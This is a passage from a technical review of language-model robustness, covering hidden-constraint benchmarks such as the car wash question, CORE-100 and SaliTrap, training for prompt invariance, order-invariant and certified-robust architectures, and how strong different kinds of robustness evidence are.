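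Jo also tested whether supplying the missing fact would help. Given only the question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 trials. When Jo added a profile of a user who drives a Honda Civic and has parked it in her driveway, the model recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials. This is one model and one question, but it suggests that the harder part is treating the car's location as relevant.

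### What changes with distance

To find out what the answers depend on, Li and colleagues, in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance. They took seven open models and measured how strongly each one leaned towards either answer before it wrote anything:

$$s(d) = \ln P(\text{walk} \mid d) - \ln P(\text{drive} \mid d)$$

Here *d* is the distance. A score of zero means both answers are equally likely, and a score of 2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive". They asked the car wash question at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For comparison, they asked about going out for coffee, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

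Anyone who has realized that the car must come along will drive whatever the distance. If this fact decided a model's answer, its car wash curve would therefore be flat and below zero. None of the seven was flat. Each fell with distance much as the coffee curve did, only from a lower starting point:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The average shift δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, depending on the model. The table shows five of the models.

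| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Shortest distance at which it prefers to drive for coffee | Shortest distance at which it prefers to drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

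The need for the car makes driving more likely, but it acts like one more consideration weighed against the short walk. Qwen3-32B favors driving to the car wash only when the trip is at least 2 kilometers long. GPT-OSS-120B is the only one of the seven models that favors driving there at every distance, but its curve falls like the others. Its preference for walking is so weak, even to a coffee shop 10 meters away, that a modest shift is enough to make it choose driving.

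Li and colleagues cite correlations of at least 0.80 as evidence that the curves share a shape. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. The shift also varies, since Qwen3-4B's two curves are 13.9 apart at 10 meters, compared with 10.1 on average. Neither point affects the finding that no curve is flat.

The scores also measure a model's leaning before it reasons, which can evidently differ considerably from what it ends up recommending. GPT-OSS-120B leaned towards driving in all six wordings of the car wash question that Li and colleagues tried at 100 meters, but it chose driving in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs, which used 50 meters and required the model to give its reasoning.

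### How a cautious habit can look like reasoning

A person who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk there, but a model that has learned to say "drive" whenever a question mentions a car wash will still tell them to drive.

CORE-100, the main test by Li and colleagues, has 100 everyday scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a small edit, like the change from a couch to a lamp. In one version an unstated constraint rules out the tempting action, and in the other the constraint is gone. They kept a scenario only if at least four of five raters agreed on the better action in each version, and the edit had to reverse that action. Ten models then chose between the two actions seven times per version. Li and colleagues express selectivity as a number:

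$$S = p_A - p_R$$

*p<sub>A</sub>* is how often the model takes the constraint-heavy action, such as driving to the car wash, when the constraint applies. *p<sub>R</sub>* is how often it takes that action when the constraint is gone. A model that always takes the action has *S* = 1 − 1 = 0, as does one that never takes it.

| | Constraint applies (*p<sub>A</sub>*) | Constraint gone (*p<sub>R</sub>*) | Selectivity |
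|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

An ordinary test would report only the first column of numbers, where Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score and ranks first of the ten models. But it also takes the cautious action in 18% of trials where there is no reason to, so its selectivity, *S*, is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, which ranks fourth. GPT-5.4's selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. A model's accuracy averaged over both versions is (1 + *S*)/2, which is 0.91 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 0.81 for GPT-5.4. The ordinary test overstates this accuracy by 9 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11 for GPT-5.4. It overstates accuracy for all ten models because they all acted on constraints that were absent more often than they missed constraints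 that were present.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the raters means little. The error range for its score is 0.82 to 0.92, and the raters have an advantage because scenarios were kept based on their judgments.

Selectivity counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a user might not. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to have the car washed makes the whole trip useless. Someone who wants safe advice could reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek R1, which has higher selectivity (0.84) but missed about 4% of the real constraints. Selectivity is still a much better measure of whether the unstated fact affects the answer than accuracy on one version.

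The models mostly missed constraints that require something to be at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash. They chose correctly 73% of the time in the 16 scenarios with this kind of constraint, and 92% to nearly 100% of the time for the other kinds. GPT-5.4 got 47% on these 16 scenarios and 100% on all the rest, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the 16. Tang found the same weakness with questions such as whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 meters along the shore. Eight models averaged 40% on that category, one of the two hardest of 20.

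### Requests that nobody could carry out

In CORE-100 one of the two actions always works, but SaliTrap, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, has 1,145 requests in which no action works. Each request contains about six numbers. One person wants to pay for groceries with 28 arcade tokens and asks how much change to expect after a discount. Another plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise the score of an exam that was marked the day before yesterday. To pass, a model has to point out the problem instead of producing the plan or the sum.

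The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps. Eight models avoided fewer than 30%, and the weakest, MiniMax-M2.7, avoided 8.8%. Wu and colleagues tried candidate requests on four strong models, kept those that made a model fail and rewrote many that didn't. All four models, including Claude Opus 4.7, are among the 12 tested. The results show that such requests are easy to find, but not how often a real user would write one or how often models fail in everyday use.

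When a model had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway, it nearly always gave a sound answer when asked only about the underlying fact. Wu and colleagues found that repeating the whole request after a warning that it contained a trap worked about as well. A milder warning that the task might be impossible corrected 98.8% of these replies from GLM-5.1 but only 60.1% of those from Claude Opus 4.6.

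When someone asks a model directly about a fact, the model doesn't have to work out that the fact is relevant. Someone who asks whether shops accept arcade tokens has already decided that this fact matters, and the frame problem is about how to make that decision.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, used probes to detect from the internal states of two open models whether a prompt contained a hidden constraint. The probes were 94.5% accurate for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% accurate for GPT-OSS-20B, but their output correlated only weakly with how strongly each model preferred the right answer (0.13 and 0.22). The researchers concluded that the models know the constraint but fail to use it.

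The probes are weaker evidence than these accuracies suggest. The prompts came from an earlier collection of scenarios, in which the two versions usually differed by much more than one fact, so a probe may have learned to recognize the wording. Better evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers copied the internal state from a prompt that stated the constraint into the run that left it unstated. This made the right answer about 600 times as likely relative to the wrong one in Qwen3-14B, and had only a small effect on prompts without the constraint. In GPT-OSS-20B it had no effect. So Qwen3-14B can use the information when it is strong enough, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B the probe found something that the answer doesn't depend on, at least in that layer. Because the two models behaved so differently, it is too early to say that such failures generally come from failing to use knowledge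 rather than lacking it.

### Whether a prompt can fix it

Reminding two models to use what they know prevented some of these failures, but not most. Wu and colleagues placed an instruction before each SaliTrap request, asking the model to check first whether the tools and conditions allow the task. GLM-5.1 then avoided 57.4% of the traps, up from 25.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided 42.5%, up from 13.4%. The instruction removed about two-fifths of GLM-5.1's failures and a third of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. For GLM-5.1, replies that did the calculation without any objection fell from 27.1% to 0.4%, so nearly all its remaining failures were replies that raised the problem too late or raised it and went along anyway.

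Li and colleagues got a much less encouraging result on CORE-100 when they tried three prompts on four models. The prompts asked the models to think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by more than chance would explain, and the gain was 0.04. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 choose the cautious action 0.4 points more often when the constraint applied and 4.9 points more often when it didn't, so its selectivity fell. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most important resource was missing, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53 because the model began to apply constraints that weren't there.

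The two results are compatible. SaliTrap contains only requests that can't be carried out, so it can't detect whether a model has started objecting to every request. If Wu and colleagues' instruction also made models object to paying with banknotes, the models' SaliTrap scores would not reflect it.

But Li and colleagues' test may also underestimate how much prompts can help, because the model must give its choice on the first line, before it can write out any conditions. Jo's experiments suggest that this order matters a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving to the car wash in 17 of 20 trials, up from none, when a prompt made it describe the situation and the task before choosing an action. In all 17 it described the task as getting the car there, and in the three failures as getting the person there. When Jo later put the same instructions inside a company's longer prompt, one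 reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then explained correctly why the car had to be at the car wash. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* notes that the longer prompt also told the model to lead with specifics, which pushed the conclusion ahead of the reasoning.

This might explain why the prompts helped GPT-5.4 so little, although it had room to improve on scenarios like the car wash. The only reliable gain was for DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, but GPT-OSS-120B also reasons first, and the same prompt seemed to make it less selective. In an earlier test by Li and colleagues, where models answered freely, listing conditions improved GPT-5.4's results both with the constraint (from 71.8% to 82.4%) and without it (from 58.9% to 70.9%). They don't trust that comparison because the two versions of each scenario differed too much and the model that graded the answers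 could see the intended constraint.

A separate check supports their doubts about the grader. They gave GPT-5.4 a description of the constraint and had it grade answers to CORE-100 scenarios from which they had removed the constraint. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When given only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it made no mistakes. This kind of grader may also explain why Li, Krishnan and Padman found that similar prompts widened the gap between accuracy with and without the constraint by more than 40 points on average. A single model graded all the replies in their study, and the effects on CORE-100, which needs no grader, were mostly a few points.

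Jo's prompt has no control either, since nobody asked the model about a gift card. A fair test would pair each SaliTrap request with one that can be carried out, such as the same groceries paid for with banknotes, and let the model reason before it answers.

### Newer models

Newer models do better than older ones in the same family. On SaliTrap, Claude Opus rose from 44.5% to 54.8% between versions 4.6 and 4.7, and GPT from 41.2% to 45.5% between 5.4 and 5.5. Jo's prompt also worked better on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than on Sonnet 4.5. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these studies date from April 2026, and both companies have since released much stronger ones, so current models probably fail less often than the rates above suggest.

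How much better the newer models are may depend on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective model on CORE-100 but came tenth of 12 on SaliTrap, where it often identified the problem and went along with the request anyway. A model can seemingly improve at choosing the action that works without improving at telling a user that nothing will work.

The car wash question is no longer much use for checking progress. People have been posting it with the right answer since February, and a model trained on those posts may have learned that people drive to a car wash without learning to check whether the car needs to be there. Such a model might also tell someone to drive there to buy a gift card.

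## What would show that robustness comes from design and not from patches?

A model that tells people to drive to the car wash for a gift card has probably had a patch. The failure that people posted about is gone, but its close relatives remain. Developers can look for this pattern in numbers. They measure how much accuracy a model loses when a question changes, train the model and measure again, both for the kinds of change they trained on and for kinds they left out. A transfer ratio compares the two improvements:

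$$T = \frac{\text{reduction of the gap on held-out changes}}{\text{reduction of the gap on trained changes}}$$

In an invented example, an assistant answers 90% of errand questions correctly in plain wording, but only 50% when the question follows a long greeting or comes inside a story. The developer trains it on questions with greetings. Accuracy rises to 80% on those questions and to 54% on the stories, so the gaps shrink by 30 points and 4 points. The transfer ratio is 4/30, or about 0.13. A developer who reported only the greeting result could truthfully say that the gap had shrunk by three quarters.

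A ratio near 1 suggests that the training changed something general, and a ratio near 0 suggests a patch. With 200 stories, a gain of 4 points could easily be due to chance. The developer has to choose the held-out changes before seeing any results and check selectivity separately.

### Training on many wordings

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested whether training can make models less sensitive to how a question is asked. They trained four open models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets, then tested the models on 11 datasets from types of task left out of training, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

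Each dataset came with several templates for wording the same question. In one test item, someone's view of a movie screen was blocked, and the model has to pick the likelier cause, a couple whispering behind them or a tall person in front. One template is worded as a request for the best option, another presents the item as an exercise, and a third lists the two causes first.

The ordinary method trains on one template per dataset. Three others use all the templates and differ in which examples they group together for each update of the parameters. They mix everything at random, put all wordings of a question into the same update, or use only one template per update. Two further methods add a term to the training objective. PPCL rewards consistent outputs:

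$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{reworded}} + \lambda_3\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{JSD}}$$

The first two terms are the usual penalty for wrong answers, one for each wording. The third measures how much the model's probabilities differ between the wordings, and is zero if the probabilities are identical. The λs set how much each term counts. The other method, CoIN, pulls together the model's internal states for prompts that mean the same and pushes apart those for prompts that look alike but mean different things.

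The score measures how much a reply's words overlap with the expected answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table averages Sadrieh and Štefánik's results over the four models.

| Training | Average wording | Best wording | Worst wording | Best-to-worst gap as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 56% |
| All templates, mixed at random | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 45% |
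| All wordings of a question in one update | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 40% |
| One template per update | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 42% |
| PPCL | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 47% |
| CoIN | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 43% |

Sadrieh and Štefánik estimate the remaining gap at 40–57%, depending on the method. Varying the templates helped with the worst wordings, especially in small models. With one template per update, the worst score of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 0.21 to 0.36. But several methods lowered the worst score of Llama 3.1 8B, which was the steadiest model to begin with. PPCL and CoIN mostly did no better than varying the templates, although CoIN gave Qwen3-8B its highest average score.

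The gap probably overstates how often a wording changes what a model would choose, because a reply that gives the right answer in unexpected words loses points. Sadrieh and Štefánik also had each model rank the possible answers instead of writing one. Their figures then give a gap of only 26% to 29% of average accuracy, and it was no smaller after varied training than after training on one template. So some of the sensitivity is in how models phrase their answers, and much of the improvement may be too. Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer to score written answers, which is stricter, because in a ranking the right answer only has to be slightly more likely than the others.

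They also checked whether the two added terms worked as intended. On new questions from the training tasks, in familiar wordings, PPCL cut the disagreement between wordings in Llama 3.2 1B from 0.109 to 0.024. On the held-out tasks, disagreement was higher with PPCL (0.088) than after training on one template (0.070), which gives a transfer ratio of about −0.2. The ratio is about −0.1 for the other small model and about 0.25 for the two models with 8 billion parameters.

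CoIN separated prompts by meaning very well at the end of the answer, where its training term applies. The separation score there was 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.063 for any other method. At the end of the question, before the model has written anything, CoIN's advantage was 0.03 or less for the Qwen models, and the Llama models did worse with CoIN than with the best of the simpler methods. A model has to choose its answer at that earlier point, so the separation came too late to be of much use.

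Putting all wordings of a question into one update helped less than it might have, perhaps because the wordings conflicted. For 57–64% of the parameters, at least two wordings pushed the value in opposite directions, and this conflict was strongest in the first layers, which are closest to the text. The models seem to have learned partly separate solutions for separate wordings.

A penalty for inconsistency could also fail in a large network for a more basic reason. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a simple kind of classifier, a learning rule that fits its training data perfectly cannot satisfy certain invariances. An algorithm that gave up the perfect fit did satisfy them. Nobody has shown that the proof carries over to language models.

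Sadrieh and Štefánik tested one method of each advanced type, used mostly short-answer tasks and did not tune CoIN's settings, so improved versions of these methods might perform better. Still, their results show that a falling training penalty is weak evidence of how a model will perform on unfamiliar tasks.

### Variety inside and outside the trained range

Training on varied inputs can eliminate a failure within the range the training covers. In *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, Yudin (2026) trained tiny transformers to read a sum such as "45+70" one character at a time and give the remainder after dividing the total by 97. The first network trained on half of the 9,409 possible sums in one fixed format and correctly answered 96.8% of a sample of the others. It was almost always wrong when the sum began eight characters later.

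Yudin then trained networks on sums at varied positions, starting with characters 10 to 30 and widening the range to 10 to 70. Each sum appeared in four versions with different positions and phrasings, and a penalty discouraged the networks from giving different answers to the four versions. One of these networks also had a different design. It used only the distances between characters, whereas the usual network learns a separate list of numbers for each position in the text.

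| Where the sum begins | Trained in one format | Trained on positions 10 to 70 | Same training, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character 0 | 99.0% | 5.0% | 32.0% |
| Character 8 | 0.7% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Character 16 | 0.3% | 96.7% | 33.7% |
| Character 64 | 1.0% | 99.3% | 36.0% |

After the varied training, the network was almost perfect from character 16 to character 64 but failed at the two positions outside that range, including the one where the first network had been nearly perfect. Yudin left these positions out on purpose, so the low scores were expected. They still show that the network had learned to handle the positions it practised without learning that position is irrelevant.

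The network that used only distances was about equally accurate at all positions, including those it had never trained on, but it was right only about a third of the time. Its design made it nearly invariant to position but also made the task much harder to learn.

Some of the benefit extended to changes that training had left out. A network trained only on varied positions got 60.3% of sums right when they appeared inside unfamiliar English questions and commands, compared with 1.2% for the first network. Those sentences also moved the sum to a new position, so part of the gain comes from handling new positions rather than unfamiliar wording. Accuracy rose to 80.5% when training included varied phrasing.

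### Guarantees about order

A designer can also rule out a failure in advance. Language models often change their answer to a multiple-choice question when someone reorders the options. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) alters the two features that normally tell a transformer about order: each token's position number, and the rule that a token can draw only on the tokens before it.

In Set-LLM, all the options start from the same position number, so none of them comes first. Tokens within an option still have an order, but they cannot attend to tokens in other options. Without that restriction, the network could not distinguish a text that calls Paris great and London awful from one that says the reverse, because "great" and "awful" would have the same position number in both texts.

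Egressy and Stühmer prove that rearranging the options then rearranges the network's internal states in the same way, so the final output is identical. The proof covers every question and every order of every set of options. Computers make small rounding errors that depend on the order in which they add numbers, so in practice Egressy and Stühmer also had to run the model at higher numerical precision.

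On a test of school science questions, the small model Gemma 2B with ordinary finetuning was right 55.2% of the time on average over all orders, but it answered only 23.7% of questions correctly in every order. With the new design, it scored 57.8% on both measures. Across five base models and four tests, the new design matched or beat the ordinary one in 18 of 20 comparisons, even when the order was random. The new design requires retraining, because a model cannot use the new position numbers without it.

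Running an ordinary model on every order and taking a vote gives the same invariance, but five options require 120 runs. *IJev* (2026) proposes reordering the options over several rounds, which takes less computation. Its invariance proof assumes a deterministic model and options sorted into a standard order beforehand. Sorting alone makes any deterministic model's answer independent of the original order, because the model always receives the same text. But a model biased towards the first option will still be biased after sorting, and rewording an option can change its alphabetical position.

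Set-LLM has no such preference for the first option, but its answers can be wrong if someone marks items as a set when their order matters. Suppose someone marks as a set the events "Sophia put the key in the basket" and "Sophia moved the key to the box". The network will provably give the same answer about where the key is, whichever event came first, so it will be wrong for at least one of the two orders.

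### Guarantees about small changes to a text

Rewording is harder to handle because nobody can list all the ways to reword a sentence. Researchers therefore prove results about simpler changes. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) considers every version of a text in which any number of words may be replaced by similar ones. A 100-word text with five choices for each word has about 10<sup>70</sup> versions, too many for any amount of added training data to cover.

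"Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions" offers one of the clearest comparisons between a patch and a design. Its design uses interval bounds. For each number that enters the network, a program finds the smallest and largest value that any permitted word could produce, then works out the possible range after each layer. If the right answer still scores highest in the worst case, no combination of permitted replacements can change the classifier's answer. On film reviews, this classifier was 75% accurate when an attacker chose the replacements. Accuracy was 35% with the patch, which was to add altered reviews to the training data, and 8% with ordinary training.

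Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, did something similar for typing errors. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. They calculate a limit *G* on how much a single such edit can change the classifier's margin, the difference between its score for the right category and its score for a rival. The classifier's answer is then safe against at least

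$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{margin}}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the margin is 2.6 and *G* is 1, no two edits can change the answer.

On news articles, their most accurate classifier was right 74.8% of the time. They could certify 38.8% of its answers against any one edit and 13.9% against any two. When they tried every possible single edit, up to about 86,000 per article, 62.1% of the answers held. So the proof missed more than a third of the answers that were safe against one edit. The restriction on *G* also reduced accuracy. On short film reviews, the classifiers were right at most 70% of the time with it and 86–89% without it.

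These single-layer classifiers are very different from a chat assistant. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that their method doesn't cover transformers, whose sensitivity to changes in the input has no fixed limit. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) imposed a limit, called a Lipschitz bound, on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary one. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10<sup>264</sup>, which is too large to be useful.

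In recent work on small classifiers, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit how quickly the sensitivity itself can change, and report certified accuracy up to 23.4% better than earlier methods. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies text classifiers against a limited number of replaced words, but its practical certificate is only as reliable as the approximation and the independence assumption behind it.

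Even a perfect certificate of this type concerns only spelling or word choice. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "The film is now worth seeing" as positive, with a certificate for any one-character edit. Replacing one letter gives "The film is not worth seeing", and the certificate guarantees that the classifier will label this positive too. Synonym swaps are safer, but *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) notes that they can also change what a text means, although people in earlier evaluations judged that the meaning usually survived.

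Excessive invariance has been observed in practice. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and Papernot (2019) found that image classifiers trained to ignore small pixel changes were more likely than ordinary ones to keep their answer when a small change had altered what the picture showed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) explains that an ordinary test may not reveal this problem because the features an overly robust classifier relies on can still predict the labels in a standard image dataset.

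### Layers that cannot reverse a signal

Instead of limiting how much an output can change, a designer can limit the direction. Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, did this to T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters that they used to summarize news. In a transformer, attention combines information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. They changed only the feed-forward layers:

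$$F(h) = h + A^{\dagger} g(Ah)$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers for a token, and *A* converts it into scores for chosen features, such as how severe a stated risk is. *g* is a small network that updates the scores, and *A*<sup>†</sup> converts the update back. The weights in *g* cannot be negative, so raising any of its inputs can never lower any of its outputs. It follows that

$$Ah \le Ah' \;\Rightarrow\; A F(h) \le A F(h')$$

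If one state scores at least as high as another on every chosen feature, it still does after both pass through the layer. A statement of severe side effects should therefore not come out weaker than a statement of mild ones.

The proof covers only individual feed-forward layers. Attention can still reverse anything, which is intentional, because words like "not" have to be able to do so. Much everyday reasoning depends on such reversals. Adding "to buy a gift card" to "I'm going to the car wash" should change the advice, and this design relies on attention, which has no guarantee, to make that change.

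Cooper and colleagues tested the model with HotFlip, an attack that replaces up to five tokens per article. It chooses the tokens and their replacements using gradients, which measure how a tiny change to each token would affect the model's error. An attack succeeded if it raised the error by more than 10%. On 100 articles, the attack succeeded 69% of the time against the original model and 19% against the new one. The fairer comparison is with a model that had the same finetuning but no restriction, against which the attack succeeded 63% of the time. Summary quality fell only slightly, from 25.0 to 24.2 on a measure of word overlap.

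Cooper and colleagues attribute the large drop from 63% to 19% to weaker gradients and offer no certificate of robustness. HotFlip needs gradients to find harmful replacements, so the restriction may have kept it from finding the model's weaknesses without removing them. Cooper and colleagues could check this by testing the restricted model on replacements that fool the unrestricted one, or on replacements found by trial and error. Their second attack, which puts the same few tokens in front of every article, can't settle the question because it raised the error by less than 1% on all three models.

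### Evidence from weakest to strongest

The weakest useful evidence is a good score on test questions that the developer has never used. It rules out memorized answers and little else. Yudin's first network scored 96.8% on such a test.

If developers hold a whole kind of change out of training, the model cannot merely have practised that change. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested models this way on unfamiliar tasks, and Recursive Language Models were similarly tested on much longer inputs than those in training. But the developer still picks the held-out changes, and may accidentally pick ones that resemble the training.

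A search for failures is less likely to mislead when someone other than the developer runs it, because that person does not start from the developer's assumptions. The searcher should know how the system works, use several methods, and look for failures of selectivity as well as invariance. Finding no failures is stronger evidence of robustness when the search method is good. HotFlip, for example, can miss failures when gradients are weak.

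Random trials are less clever than a determined searcher, but they put a number on what remains. For an invented example, suppose an assistant answers 1,000 randomly chosen errand questions without a mistake. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx \frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\%$$

If a model gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 such trials, an assistant that answers 100,000 similar questions a day could still be giving up to about 300 wrong answers daily. To get the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need 3 million trials without a failure. The limit also applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the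 trials, so a thousand questions about car washes would leave the failure rate for boat repairs unknown.

Evidence about a model's mechanism can apply to inputs that nobody has tried. If researchers find the computation that produces the right answers, and changing it changes the answers as predicted, they have some reason to expect the same behaviour wherever that computation runs. This also rules out, at least on the inputs they examined, that the model is right for the wrong reason. The theorem about robust agents implies that if a system copes with a wide enough range of shifts, researchers should also be able to recover an approximate causal model from its decisions.

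*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) points out that a model can describe a structure without its computation respecting that structure. For example, it may correctly explain that the order of the options doesn't matter and then change its answer when someone reorders them. Asking a model how it works is therefore poor evidence about the mechanism. Rezaee's review of 186 papers includes a better test, in which other researchers removed the language model from three well-known systems for forecasting time series. The much smaller systems that remained did as well or better, so the language model was not what made the forecasts accurate.

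This kind of evidence loses its value once developers train on it. The states of CoIN's models would have looked excellent at the end of the answer, because training had rewarded exactly that measurement. Measurements at the end of the question were more trustworthy, because no training term applied there.

A proof is the strongest evidence because it rules out every exception in the class it covers, including those a search would miss, but it can't show that the class was the right one to choose. Every proof about the networks described here concerns the form of the input or a single part of the network, so claims about meaning also need one of the other kinds of evidence. Set-LLM, for example, would need tests of whether people or software mark the right things as sets.

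### Whether larger models are steadier

One recent study suggests that developers can't rely on scale alone to bring invariance. In March 2026, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, gave seven open models 19 problems in subjects such as physics, economics and statistics. They also gave the models altered versions of each problem, including a paraphrase, a version with the facts reordered, longer and shorter versions, and versions set in an exam or a business. They concluded that size does not predict robustness and that, within a family, smaller models tended to be steadier. The table shows the three families that had models of two sizes. An answer counts as steady if its score changed by less than 0.05.

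| Model | Average score | Steady answers | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 70B | 0.667 | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 0.618 | 67.1% | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.514 | 79.6% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.529 | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.445 | 27.0% | 0.211 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.441 | 64.5% | 0.143 |

The larger model gave more steady answers in two of the three families, while the smaller one had the lower average change in two of the three. These results suggest that size alone doesn't determine steadiness, but they don't show that smaller models are steadier.

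The scoring makes even that uncertain. De Zarzà and colleagues use a small language model to convert each solution into a list of numbers, then measure how close it is to a reference solution. A solution that ends in the wrong number can score almost the same as a correct one, so a model with stable scores may be consistently wrong. They also ran each version only once, with random sampling, so some of the changes would have occurred without any rewording. The percentages match a count over all eight versions of each problem, which would include the unchanged version and one that adds a contrast with another scenario. They admit that adding this contrast does not strictly preserve the meaning.

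Larger models do better more clearly on tests that score exact answers, at least when the order of options changes. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that smaller models in a family are generally more vulnerable to reordered answers. Egressy and Stühmer's results are consistent with this. On questions about everyday physical tasks, an unfavourable order lowered the scores of the ordinary Llama models by 8.2 points with 1 billion parameters, 5.2 with 3 billion and 4.5 with 8 billion. Sadrieh and Štefánik's results for rewording are mixed. The gap between the best and worst wordings was 0.42 for the smaller Llama model and 0.21 for the larger, but 0.31 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.34 for the larger.

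The larger models tested were less sensitive to order, but size did not remove the sensitivity, whereas Set-LLM removed it in the smallest model. However, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.3% in its least favourable order, while the 1-billion-parameter Set-LLM scored 81.7% in every order. All these models are far behind the strongest ones of late 2026, and the pattern may not hold for those.
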